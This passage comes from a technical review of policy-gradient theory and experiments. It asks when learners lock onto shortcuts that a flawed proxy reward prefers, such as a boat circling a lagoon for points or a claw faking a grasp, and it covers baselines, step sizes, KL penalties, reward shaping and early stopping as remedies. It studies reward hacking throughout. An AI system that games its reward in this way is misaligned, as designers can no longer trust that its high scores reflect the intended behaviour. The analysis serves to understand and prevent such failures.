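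The plain gradient's results were less consistent. In the four rooms, shifting the baseline up or down by the same amount made little difference. When the researchers scaled the shift to the size of the rewards at stake, the higher baseline preserved more randomness, as expected, but the learner earned less reward. In a smaller grid with a near goal worth 0.8 and a far goal worth 1, the plain gradient got stuck more often with low baselines. Chung and colleagues say they don't fully understand the difference between the two gradients in these tasks, so the advice to prefer a high baseline is well supported only for the single-choice problems.

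### Sampling every action often enough

Chung and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for the off-policy sampling they propose. The learner samples actions from a separate *behaviour policy* and divides each update by the probability that this policy gave the sampled action. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the smallest probability that the behaviour policy gives any action at step $t$. If $t\,\epsilon_t^2$ grows without limit, the learner's own policy converges in probability to the best action with any bounded baseline.

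The condition comes from comparing the best action's average lead with the accumulated random error. Because of the reweighting, the score of action $i$ rises by $\alpha(r_i - b)$ per step on average, where $r_i$ is its reward, however rarely the learner's own policy would choose it. After $t$ steps, the best action leads action $i$ by about $\alpha t(r_1 - r_i)$. Single updates can be as large as about $1/\epsilon_t$, so the accumulated random error is on the order of $\sqrt{t}/\epsilon_t$. The lead outgrows the error exactly when $t\,\epsilon_t^2$ tends to infinity.

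A constant share of random actions is therefore enough. A shrinking share also works if it shrinks slowly enough. For example, $t^{-1/4}$ meets the condition, but $t^{-1/2}$ does not. In the trap described above, the probability of the better action falls exponentially, which is much faster than the condition allows. The theorem assumes a one-step problem with a single best action. That action is best under the proxy reward, so it may itself be a shortcut.

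### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned committal behaviour into a number. They imagine that the learner draws the same action $a$ every time and ask how fast the update rule makes that action certain. Writing $\pi_t(a)$ for the probability of $a$ after $t$ draws, the *committal rate* is

$$\kappa(a) = \sup\big\{c \ge 0 :\ t^{c}\,[1-\pi_t(a)] \text{ stays bounded as } t \to \infty\big\}$$

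The rate is 1 if the probability of doing anything else shrinks like $1/t$, 2 if it shrinks like $1/t^2$, and infinite if it shrinks exponentially.

The critical committal rate is 1. Suppose the chance of trying something else on draw $t$ is $1/t$, starting from the second draw. The chance of still repeating the same action after $T$ draws is then $1/T$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows, so the learner is certain to try something else eventually. If the chance on draw $t$ is $1/t^2$ instead, the learner has a one-half chance of repeating the action forever. Mei and colleagues prove that a learner can be sure of reaching the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action.

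They calculated the rate for several update rules, assuming noiseless positive rewards and no baseline. The plain gradient has a rate of exactly 1. The natural gradient and the *normalised gradient*, which rescales every update to the same length, have infinite rates. These two rules can therefore get stuck forever on any action, even if a batch of fixed size is collected before each update.

A low committal rate does not guarantee that a rule will learn the best action. A rule that never changes the policy has a rate of zero and learns nothing. The natural gradient with a baseline above the best available reward also has a rate of zero, but it lowers the probability of every action it samples, so the policy never settles on one.

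Sampling reverses the ranking of the methods. With exact gradients, the natural and normalised gradients approach the best action exponentially fast, while the plain gradient's remaining loss shrinks only like $1/t$. With sampled gradients, only the two fast methods can fail. Mei and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general for rules that commit equally fast to the best action and at least one worse action, provided that drawing the best action never counts against it. No such rule can both be certain to converge to the best action and have some chance of converging faster than $1/t$.

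One remedy is to run the fast method several times and keep the run with the highest proxy reward. This works here because a learner stuck on an inferior shortcut gets visibly less of that reward. If 22% of runs get stuck, as in the worst of Chung and colleagues' simulations, three independent runs all get stuck only about 1% of the time.

Mei and colleagues also use the trade-off to explain why PPO's results vary so much across random seeds, since PPO is derived from the natural gradient. This part of the argument is weaker because PPO normally subtracts an estimate of the value baseline, and a later paper by several of the same researchers showed that subtracting the exact value baseline removes the natural gradient's excessive commitment.

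### What the value baseline guarantees

That later paper, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, proves that the natural gradient with a value baseline converges to the best action with probability 1, and that the remaining loss shrinks like $1/t$. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so the improvement cannot be due to lower variance.

An action's advantage shrinks as the action comes to dominate the policy. Suppose circling has probability $1-q$, with $q$ small. The policy's expected reward is then nearly the reward for circling, and the advantage of circling can't exceed $q$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each draw of circling therefore raises its score by at most about $\alpha q$. Because $q$ shrinks exponentially as the score rises, the score grows only like $\log t$ and $q$ falls only like $1/t$. The baseline has lowered the committal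 rate from infinity to 1, which is just low enough that the learner must eventually try another action. Once it draws finishing, the expected reward rises above 0.7, and circling begins to lose probability.

The guarantee requires the policy to keep a separate score for every action in every situation, and the baseline to be the true expected reward, which a real learner can only estimate. When rewards are noisy, a single lucky reward for a rare bad action could produce an enormous update in its favour. The proof for this case therefore makes the step size proportional to the sampled action's probability and to the size of its true advantage, which the learner doesn't know. Multiplying by the action's probability also cancels the division by that probability that defines the natural gradient for a softmax policy, so this version no longer gives rare actions the large boost that made the method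 attractive.

The paper extends the result to tasks with many steps, assuming that training can begin in every possible situation. A boat that always starts on the starting line doesn't meet this assumption, but one that starts at random points around the lagoon and the course might. The brick-stacking arm's new starting points helped in a similar way.

Even when convergence is guaranteed, it can take very long. The bound on the remaining loss after $t$ updates is proportional to $1/(c^2t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has during training (strictly, the bound uses an average of $c^2$ over possible runs). If that probability dips to 0.001, $1/c^2$ is a million. In one simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the best action had a mean reward of 0.97, while the second-best had a mean reward of 0.95 and began with a probability of 0.88. The learner's mean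 reward stayed near 0.95 for about eight million updates before it found the best action.

### Plain gradients with a constant step size

The plain gradient has a committal rate of 1 even without a baseline, because its update for the sampled action includes the factor $1-\pi(a)$, which approaches zero as the action becomes certain. Chung and colleagues proved that this gradient finds the better of two actions with any baseline, if the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule. In practice people often keep the step size constant, and later work covers that case.

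*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gave the first proof that a learner with a constant step size can reach the best action. The noise in the updates vanishes as the policy becomes deterministic, so nothing else has to suppress it. But the proof required very small steps, below about 0.00007 in one four-action example.

*Small steps no more* (2025) then removed the limit and proved that any constant step size leads to the best action with probability 1. If the learner drew an action only finitely often, that action's score would stay finite. If it drew only one action infinitely often, all the scores would stay finite and every action would keep some minimum probability, so the learner would draw them all infinitely often, a contradiction. The learner must therefore draw at least two actions infinitely often. A similar contradiction shows that the best action must be among them,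 and the average update to the scores then favours it.

The same paper's simulations show that this can mean little for a real training run. The four actions have mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, with some noise, and each run lasts a million steps. All ten runs converged with step sizes of 1 and 10, but one run in ten was still far from the best action with a step size of 100, and three in ten were with a step size of 1,000.

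For a step size of 1,000, we can reconstruct the reason. Suppose the first draw is the second-best action and pays exactly 0.05. From a uniform start, this raises the action's score by 37.5 and lowers each of the others by 12.5. The other actions then have a combined probability of about $6 \times 10^{-22}$. The theorem still guarantees that the learner will eventually draw one of them, but the expected wait is over $10^{21}$ steps.

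The proof also assumes that no two actions pay exactly the same. That leaves out ties such as the claw's fake grasp.

Since convergence can take arbitrarily long, some recent papers instead study *regret*, the total reward a learner loses compared with always taking the best action. If regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, the learner is not improving over the period studied. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) examines a continuous-time approximation of the plain gradient. With two actions, a step size slightly below the difference between their rewards gives nearly the lowest possible regret.

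More actions make the problem much harder. Lattimore constructs a case with many bad actions and two good ones whose rewards differ by a small gap $\Delta$. The learner quickly abandons the bad actions and has to redistribute their probability before it can tell which good action is better. A small random lead for one of the good actions tends to widen, so the policy in effect picks between them at random. Once the bad actions are gone, the learner is left with a two-action problem in which the worse action may already have nearly all the probability. Regret then grows in proportion to the length of training unless the step size is about $\Delta^2$ or smaller. For a gap of 0.01, that is a step size of about 0.0001.

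A learner might pick up an inferior shortcut early in a game in a similar way. Finishing a lap badly and circling a lagoon could both score far better than random driving, and which one the policy commits to while it learns to stop crashing could depend on chance.

Researchers have not settled how small the steps must be in general. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds that the largest step size that keeps regret logarithmic is inversely proportional to the number of actions, as Baudry and colleagues had conjectured. This can be compatible with Lattimore's example, in which the learner fails over training periods up to roughly exponential in the number of actions. A learner could fail for that whole period and still have logarithmic regret in the very long run.

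### What fails to carry over to neural networks

All the convergence proofs above give each action its own score. A neural network computes its scores from shared parameters, so an update in one situation changes the scores in others. The first step of the argument in *Small steps no more* then no longer holds, because updates made elsewhere can keep lowering the score of an action the learner has stopped drawing. Sharing can also help, for example if learning to steer through one bend raises the score of good steering in the next. We can't tell from the theorems which effect is larger, and the paper lists both neural networks and multi-step tasks as open problems.

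The optimiser also differs, because deep-learning code commonly uses Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. The plain gradient is safe because its updates shrink as the policy becomes deterministic, and Adam partly undoes that shrinking. In this respect Adam resembles the normalised gradient, which has an infinite committal rate, though none of these proofs covers Adam.

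Negative results about single-choice problems transfer to multi-step tasks more easily than positive ones. Multi-step tasks include single-choice problems as a special case, so an update rule that can fail on a single choice has no general guarantee on multi-step tasks. But finding out how often it fails on a particular robot or game takes experiments with deep networks.

### Escape after the reward is repaired

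The same mathematics gives an estimate for what happens when a designer repairs the reward and keeps training the same policy, a question that case reports leave open. Let $p$ be the remaining probability of the right action, here finishing, and suppose the reward for finishing is now 1 higher than the reward for circling. As before, the policy is $p = \sigma(\theta)$.

The expected plain gradient is $p(1-p)$, so $\theta$ rises by $\alpha p(1-p)$ per step. For small steps, the time to reach $p = 1/2$ is the integral of $1/[\alpha p(1-p)]$ over $\theta$ from its starting value to 0. Since $1/[p(1-p)] = 2 + e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta}$, this comes to

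$$T_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\frac{1-p}{p} - \frac{p}{1-p} + 2\ln\frac{1-p}{p}\right] \approx \frac{1}{\alpha p}$$

The natural gradient divides out the factor $p(1-p)$, so $\theta$ rises by $\alpha$ per step and

$$T_{\text{natural}} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{1-p}{p} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

With $p = 0.001$, the plain gradient needs about $1{,}013/\alpha$ steps and the natural gradient about $6.9/\alpha$. A reward gap of $\Delta$ instead of 1 divides both figures by $\Delta$. The repaired toy race has a gap of 0.3, so the figures become roughly $3{,}400/\alpha$ and $23/\alpha$ if we ignore drifting.

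These times are for a learner that follows the expected gradient exactly. Once its baseline has settled to the value of the current policy, a learner that updates on one sampled episode at a time has to sample an episode that finishes before it can make much progress. Until then, its circling episodes have an advantage of almost zero, and each one moves $\theta$ by only about $0.000001\alpha$ under the plain gradient or $0.001\alpha$ under the natural gradient. The first finish takes 1,000 episodes on average, and there is a 37% chance of no finish in the first 1,000.

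When a finish is sampled, the plain gradient raises $\theta$ by about $\alpha$. With a step size of 1, that lifts the probability of finishing from 0.1% to 0.27%, and the learner needs about 1,600 episodes on average to reach one half, most of them spent waiting for the first finish. The natural gradient raises $\theta$ by $999\alpha$ in a single update, which makes finishing practically certain. Its average of seven steps is misleading, since the chance of drawing any finish within seven episodes is only 0.7% and the average is small because the rare jump is so large.

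With only two actions, the outdated baseline can make finishing more likely before the learner ever samples it, because the baseline discourages circling until it adapts to the repaired reward. The lowest-variance baseline, $1-p$, has this effect. Each draw of either action raises $\theta$ by $\alpha$, so the natural gradient with a step size of 1 brings the probability of finishing to one half in seven steps, even if the learner never finishes in that time. This no longer works with a third action, drifting, because making circling less likely also makes drifting more likely, and the natural gradient leaves the ratio between finishing and drifting unchanged.

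How small $p$ gets depends on how long the learner trained on the faulty reward. On average, the repaired reward moves $\theta$ back along the same path, at a speed proportional to the new reward gap. If circling used to give 0.2 more reward than finishing and now gives 0.3 less, then 3,000 steps of expected-gradient training past the point where both were equally likely take 2,000 steps to undo. This holds for both the plain and the natural gradient.

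But the two rules leave $p$ at very different levels. With a gap of 1 in favour of circling and a step size of 1, 1,013 steps of the expected plain gradient reduce the probability of finishing from one half to 0.001. The same number of natural-gradient steps reduces it to about $10^{-440}$. A sampled natural gradient can reduce it even faster. If the learner draws a finish while the faulty reward is in force and $p$ is 0.001, that one episode lowers $\theta$ by 999. After the repair, such a learner will never draw finishing from its own policy in any realistic amount of training, and with an accurate value baseline, the circling episodes it does draw move it almost no distance away from circling. If a separate behaviour policy supplied finishing episodes at a constant rate, reweighted as in Chung and colleagues' theorem, $\theta$ would again rise by $\alpha$ per step on average, and the learner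 would need about a thousand steps to recover.

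## Theory of why better optimisation keeps a shortcut the reward prefers

The convergence theorems above guarantee convergence to the action with the highest proxy reward, whether or not the designer wanted that action. When that action is a shortcut, a learner that converges as guaranteed ends up hacking the reward.

A baseline can't change this through the average update. The action probabilities always sum to 1, so any baseline $b$ contributes nothing on average:

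$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) \;=\; b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) \;=\; b\,\nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

A baseline affects only the path a policy takes under sampled updates, and a good baseline is one that leads that path to the highest-reward action. For noiseless rewards, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* proves that no single natural-gradient update with the exact value baseline lowers the policy's expected reward. If a policy can only finish the race for a reward of 1 or circle for a reward of 1.2, every episode therefore moves it toward circling.

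### The three-armed bandit with its labels swapped

Chung and colleagues' bandit pays 1, 0.7 and 0, and so far the action that pays 1 has stood for finishing. If circling instead pays 1 and finishing pays 0.7, the learner still receives the same rewards, so every result holds with the labels swapped. A baseline between 0.7 and 1, which previously guaranteed that the learner finished, now guarantees that it circles. In Chung and colleagues' simulations, all the runs with the raised baseline or the value baseline would count as hacking. Only some runs with the lowered or the minimum-variance baseline would end up finishing, and those runs previously counted as failures.

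A committal update rule can leave a learner on the intended behaviour, but only by luck. One example is the natural gradient with a step size of 1 and a fixed baseline of 0, applied to the race without drifting as an option. If the policy starts out finishing in 90% of episodes, multiplying out the probabilities gives it about an 82% chance of settling on finishing. If it starts at 10%, the chance is about 15%. The rule mostly locks in whatever the policy was already doing. In the first case, not training would have been slightly better.

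In the two-action simulations described earlier, a larger step size raised the share of learners stuck on the lower-reward action from 5% to 22%. If the higher-reward action had been a shortcut, an experimenter who only counted hacks would have concluded that large steps reduce reward hacking.

### Noisy checkers

Rewards are often noisy as well as wrong. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed noisy rewards for a language model that writes programs and earns 1 if an automatic checker accepts the program and 0 otherwise. They use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each question, uses the group's average reward as the baseline, and divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

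Let $J$ be the checker's acceptance rate for correct programs minus its acceptance rate for incorrect ones, and let $p$ be the probability that the policy writes an incorrect program. In the simplest version of the model, $p$ changes on average at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone determines whether the policy gets better or worse, and the step size determines how fast. GRPO inherits PPO's clip, and Rad and colleagues show that for small steps the clip leaves this average drift unchanged.

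An experiment tested the prediction by corrupting the checker's verdicts while training a small model that initially solved about 13% of validation problems. Accuracy rose to 20.8% with a perfect checker, but fell to 0.16% with one that accepted 60% of incorrect programs and 50% of correct ones. When $J$ was 0.3, accuracy rose only to between 14.6% and 16.0%. These results support the predicted direction of change, but training stopped after 1,410 updates, so they can't show that learners with noisy rewards eventually catch up.

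The model also assumes that every incorrect program has the same chance of passing the checker, but a shortcut usually passes more often than other incorrect programs. If correct programs pass 90% of the time and one shortcut always passes, the shortcut has a higher expected reward than a correct program, even if the checker rejects nearly all other incorrect programs and $J$ is high.

### Entropy bonuses

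If no sound update rule avoids a reward-preferred shortcut, the designer can try changing the objective. Let finishing pay 1.0 and circling 1.2 again. An entropy bonus with weight $\tau$, also called the temperature, makes the learner maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \tau\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

subject to the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative for each action equal to a constant $\lambda$, which enforces that constraint, gives $r(a) - \tau\log\pi(a) - \tau = \lambda$. Solving for the policy gives

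$$\pi(a) \propto e^{r(a)/\tau}, \qquad \frac{\pi(\text{circle})}{\pi(\text{finish})} = e^{0.2/\tau}$$

The odds in favour of circling over finishing are 7.4 to 1 at a temperature of 0.1 and 1.2 to 1 at a temperature of 1. They approach even odds as the temperature rises but never fall below them. A high temperature also makes useless actions more likely. If drifting has a reward of 0, the policy drifts in 14% of episodes at a temperature of 1. With a thousand different useless actions, it would finish in fewer than 0.3% of episodes.

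An entropy bonus can favour the intended behaviour only when there are more ways to carry it out than to take the shortcut. If a learner can finish in $n$ distinct ways and circle in only one, the odds of circling become $e^{0.2/\tau}/n$. At a temperature of 0.1, eight equally good ways to finish are enough to make finishing more likely overall. But this depends on how the designer happened to divide behaviour into actions, and the bonus equally favours a shortcut with many variants.

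*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the objective more thoroughly by dividing each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy produces that outcome. The resulting policy chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the toy race, it would circle less often than a policy trained on the usual objective, but it would still circle in 55% of episodes and finish in 45%.

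### KL penalties

A KL penalty can do something an entropy bonus can't, because it brings in information about which behaviour the designer prefers. With a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and weight $\beta$, the learner loses $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty in a way that makes the solution easy to find:

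$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$$

$H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy. The penalty is therefore an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ for each action. Putting that extra reward into the earlier solution gives

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference policy finishes in half of all episodes, circles in one in a thousand, and drifts in the rest. The odds of circling over finishing are then $0.002\,e^{0.2/\beta}$. These odds reach 1 when $e^{0.2/\beta} = 500$, so circling becomes more likely than finishing only when the weight $\beta$ falls below $0.2/\ln 500 \approx 0.032$.

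The threshold is the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the reference odds, so it rises in proportion to the gap but falls only slowly as the reference policy improves. If the reference circled in one in a million episodes instead of one in a thousand, the threshold would only fall to about 0.015. If the learner found a shortcut with a reward 1 higher than that for finishing, the threshold would rise to 0.16. A weight large enough to prevent the exploits a designer knew about can therefore be too small to prevent one with a higher reward.

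A designer could also turn the penalty around and charge $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, usually called the forward KL. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the solution for this version, $\pi(a) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/(\lambda - r(a))$, with $\lambda$ again chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. The paper proves that the best-paid behaviour takes nearly all the probability once the reward gap is large compared with $\beta$. Applying both formulas to the race, with drifting paying 0, gives these shares:

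| Weight $\beta$ | Usual penalty: finishes | Usual penalty: circles | Forward penalty: finishes | Forward penalty: circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.3% | 80% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 25% | 71% |
| 0.04 | 77% | 23% | 10% | 88% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 98% | 5% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001% | over 99.99% | 2.5% | 97% |

The forward penalty mainly penalises a policy for neglecting what the reference does often, while the usual penalty penalises it for doing what the reference does rarely. Circling is rare in the reference, so the usual penalty suppresses it much better at moderate weights. When the weight is too low, however, finishing almost disappears under the usual penalty, while a little of it remains under the forward penalty.

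*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the usual KL penalty keeps every action's probability above zero if the reference policy does, and presents this as protection against collapse. In the last row of the table, a policy with this protection finishes only one race in a million. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself causes this loss of diversity, whichever algorithm optimises it. Their remedy rescales the rewards so that every high-reward behaviour keeps substantial probability, presumably including a shortcut that earns high reward.

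When two behaviours receive the same reward, as with the claw's real and fake grasps, the exponentials cancel and the odds between them stay as they were in the reference policy, whatever the weight of the KL penalty. The penalty therefore works well in this case if the reference policy rarely fakes a grasp.

All of this assumes a fixed reference. Some methods periodically reset the reference to the current policy, and each reset multiplies the odds in favour of circling by $e^{0.2/\beta}$ if training reaches the optimum in between. At a weight of 0.1 the factor is 7.4, so a policy that starts at odds of 0.002 becomes more likely to circle than to finish in the fourth round, even though the weight is three times the threshold. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, warn of this kind of drift in training image generators, and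 say that it can amplify reward hacking. They add a second penalty that anchors the model to its fixed, pretrained version. (Penalties on the situations a policy visits, instead of on its choice of actions, come up below with the experiments that test them.)

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Changing the objective limits the damage from a bad proxy. Another approach is to find a proxy that is safe under any amount of optimisation. If the learner can randomise, the only proxies that meet Skalse and colleagues' strict standard for this are constant rewards and those that rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

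The reason is that expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action. Suppose the designer values only finishing. Under the proxy, a policy that always finishes earns 1, and so does one that circles in five episodes out of six and drifts in the sixth. If the second policy circles slightly more often, it earns more than the first, even though the designer prefers the first. Any non-constant proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward will similarly score some worse policy above a better one.

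Skalse and colleagues prove that the same result holds among only the policies that earn close to the maximum proxy reward, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because each set still contains a small region in which every probability can vary. An imperfect proxy therefore remains hackable even if the learner is guaranteed to optimise it almost perfectly.

The result changes if the learner must choose from a finite list of sufficiently different policies, such as all the deterministic ones. There is then always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, but finding it takes care. In another version of the cleaning-robot example, the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, and a proxy that gives 1 per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning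 the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 in total, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

A proxy can also fail this standard because of a policy that has low proxy reward and high true reward but never appears in training. Skalse and colleagues still conclude that preventing reward hacking means limiting the available policies, controlling the optimisation, or not relying on reward maximisation.

### Shaping rewards that keep the best policy

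The points in CoastRunners were a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) describes a kind of shaping that can't do this. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for each situation $s$, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the learner moves from $s$ to $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight the learner puts on the next step relative to the current one. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the added rewards cancel in pairs:

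$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on the starting state, which is set before the learner acts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

In a boat race, the potential could be the fraction of the course completed. A boat that goes forward and then loops back would lose the reward it had gained. Points for targets could also fit the scheme if the game deducted them when a target reappeared, so that circling earned nothing overall. The designer also has to remove any remaining potential when time runs out, or the learner can gain reward by ending the episode in a state with high potential.

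Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy under the original reward unchanged, even if that policy is a shortcut. It adds no new shortcuts that the reward prefers, and its quicker feedback may help a learner get past a shortcut that scores lower than the best policy. But if the original reward gives 1.2 for circling and 1 for finishing, no potential can make finishing score higher.

### Stopping early

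A designer who can't repair the proxy could stop training before it does harm. Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it, suggests that true reward will often rise at first and fall later. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically and derives a stopping rule from it.

A policy's *occupancy measure* lists how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is a linear function of this list. The lists that policies can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and its corners are deterministic policies. The proxy and the true reward are two directions in this space, separated by an angle $\theta$. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. But once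 the learner reaches a face of the polytope, it can only keep raising the proxy by moving along that face, which can lower the true reward.

The rule stops training when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. Continuing past that point would reduce at least one possible true reward within the angle $\theta$ of the proxy.

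In the toy race, the list contains the three action probabilities. Suppose the true reward is 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, while the proxy gives 1 for finishing, 1.2 for circling and 0 for drifting. After subtracting each reward's average, the angle between them is about 69 degrees, and under the rule, training stops when the gain falls below 0.85.

1. The policy starts with equal probabilities. Moving straight in the proxy's direction gains 0.91 per unit of distance, so training continues.
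2. Drifting reaches zero when the policy finishes in 45% of episodes and circles in 55%. The true reward has risen from 0.33 to 0.45.
3. From here the policy can only trade finishing for circling, which gains 0.14 per unit. The rule stops training. Without it, the policy would go on to circle in every episode and the true reward would fall to 0.

The designer has to supply an upper limit on the angle. In this example, any limit above about 9 degrees stops training at the right place, but a limit of 5 degrees would let training continue until the learner ends up circling.

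Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids and random decision problems, where they could compute policies exactly. True reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments without early stopping, and never fell with it. However, the rule gave up a lot of reward because it guards against every possible true reward within the angle. Average losses ranged from 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. A game or robot learner would also have to estimate its occupancy measure from sampled episodes, which Karwowski and colleagues warn could be resource-intensive and noisy.

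### Learners that never reach the optimum

The argument so far is mostly about where training ends up if it runs long enough, but real training runs stop much sooner. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* describes the exploration behind its convergence theorem as "weak" and leaves optimal rates in finite time to future work. An update rule could therefore prevent hacking in practice if it made the shortcut take longer to find than the training run lasts.

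Suppose a policy nearly always finishes, for a reward of 1, and circles in one episode in a million, for 1.2. It updates after every episode, with an exact value baseline. The following are the average numbers of episodes until it circles half the time:

| Update rule | Step size | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 1 | 1 million |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 5.5 million |
| Plain gradient | 0.1 | 50 million |

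The natural gradient makes the same large jump that rescued the learner in the repaired race after a single circling episode. The plain gradient with a step size of 1 multiplies the odds of circling by about 1.22 each time it samples circling, so it spends most of its time waiting for the first few samples of circling. In a training run of ten million episodes, the first two learners would almost always end up circling and the third almost never would, although all three approach the same policy in the long run.

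The smaller step size also slows learning of the intended behaviour, but in this example the delay does little harm. If a policy starts out finishing in 10% of episodes and otherwise drifts, the expected plain gradient takes about 13 steps to raise the finishing rate to 50% with a step size of 1, and about 130 with a step size of 0.1. The smaller step size delays finishing and circling by roughly the same factor, and it is worth using here only because circling starts out much rarer than finishing.

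In many of the case reports, the shortcut was easier to find by chance than the intended behaviour. For example, random steering will hit a few targets in a lagoon long before it completes a lap. No step size helps in such cases, because the learner reaches the shortcut first and a correct update keeps it there. Rad and colleagues note that this kind of training can never create a behaviour whose starting probability is exactly zero, which would rule out some shortcuts. However, a neural network that shares parameters across situations rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, and deliberate exploration makes rare behaviour more common.

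This protection lasts only as long as the learner's search is weak. Skalse and colleagues cite Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated running robot on which researchers had compared algorithms for years. A better-optimised learner learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

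## Experiments on step size, baseline and optimiser

The proofs cover single choices, so they don't establish how often learners with neural networks get stuck on tasks with many steps. *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes* (Jordan, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) tests this in a small two-dimensional world with two goals. The reward is 1 at the near goal and 10 at the far goal, minus 0.01 for every step. A direct trip yields a total of about 0.9 at the near goal and 9.8 at the far one, so the near goal is an inferior shortcut.

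They started with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, which makes one update per batch (here 50 episodes). They drew 800 step sizes at random between $10^{-8}$ and $10^4$ and ran each learner until its returns were reliably near the optimum or it reached 100,000 episodes. They repeated this with linear policies and neural networks, with discrete and continuous actions, and with plain gradient steps and RMSprop, an optimiser that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients.

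Training was slow but usually succeeded with step sizes below the fastest one. Above it, training times rose steeply and many runs never found a good policy, which Jordan and colleagues call the *cliff of overcommitment*. The fastest step size was at the edge of this cliff or slightly past it, so someone who tunes for speed on one task may well choose a step size that fails on the next.

Their explanation is that large steps make the policy nearly deterministic before it has found the far goal. The entropy measurements fit this. Larger steps made entropy fall faster, and the runs that went longest without success all had low entropy. Large steps also sometimes made the policy worse outright, but this happened in successful runs too, and a policy that was still random enough could recover. A few low-entropy runs did find the far goal late in training.

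Two things limit what we can infer about shortcuts. The experiment counts any run without a near-optimal policy as a failure, whether it settled at the near goal or reached neither goal. Some neural-network policies also failed even with small steps, especially with continuous actions, and overcommitment doesn't explain those failures.

PPO showed the same sharp drop in performance, both in the two-goal world and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. On Ant, step sizes above the best one gave lower returns and a narrower spread of actions, although the spread widened again at the largest step sizes, probably because training diverged. Ant has no known shortcut, so the poor policies there may have been bad gaits rather than shortcuts. Jordan and colleagues also argue that guaranteeing that every update improves the policy isn't enough. Committing fully to any better-than-average action improves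 the policy but can still leave the learner stuck.

### PPO's clip and rare actions

Because PPO's clip is relative, it favours actions that are already common. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, work through an example with rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50, where the policy initially picks these actions with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. In their simplified PPO, an action with a positive reward gains 20% of its current probability when the learner draws it, an action with a negative reward loses 20%, and the other two actions split the difference equally. The average change in the probability of the best action is

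$$0.2\left(0.2^2 - \frac{0.6^2}{2} + \frac{0.2^2}{2}\right) = -0.024$$

The three terms come from drawing the best, second-best and worst actions. The best action's probability therefore falls from 20% to an average of 17.6% after one update, and to about 0.1% after six.

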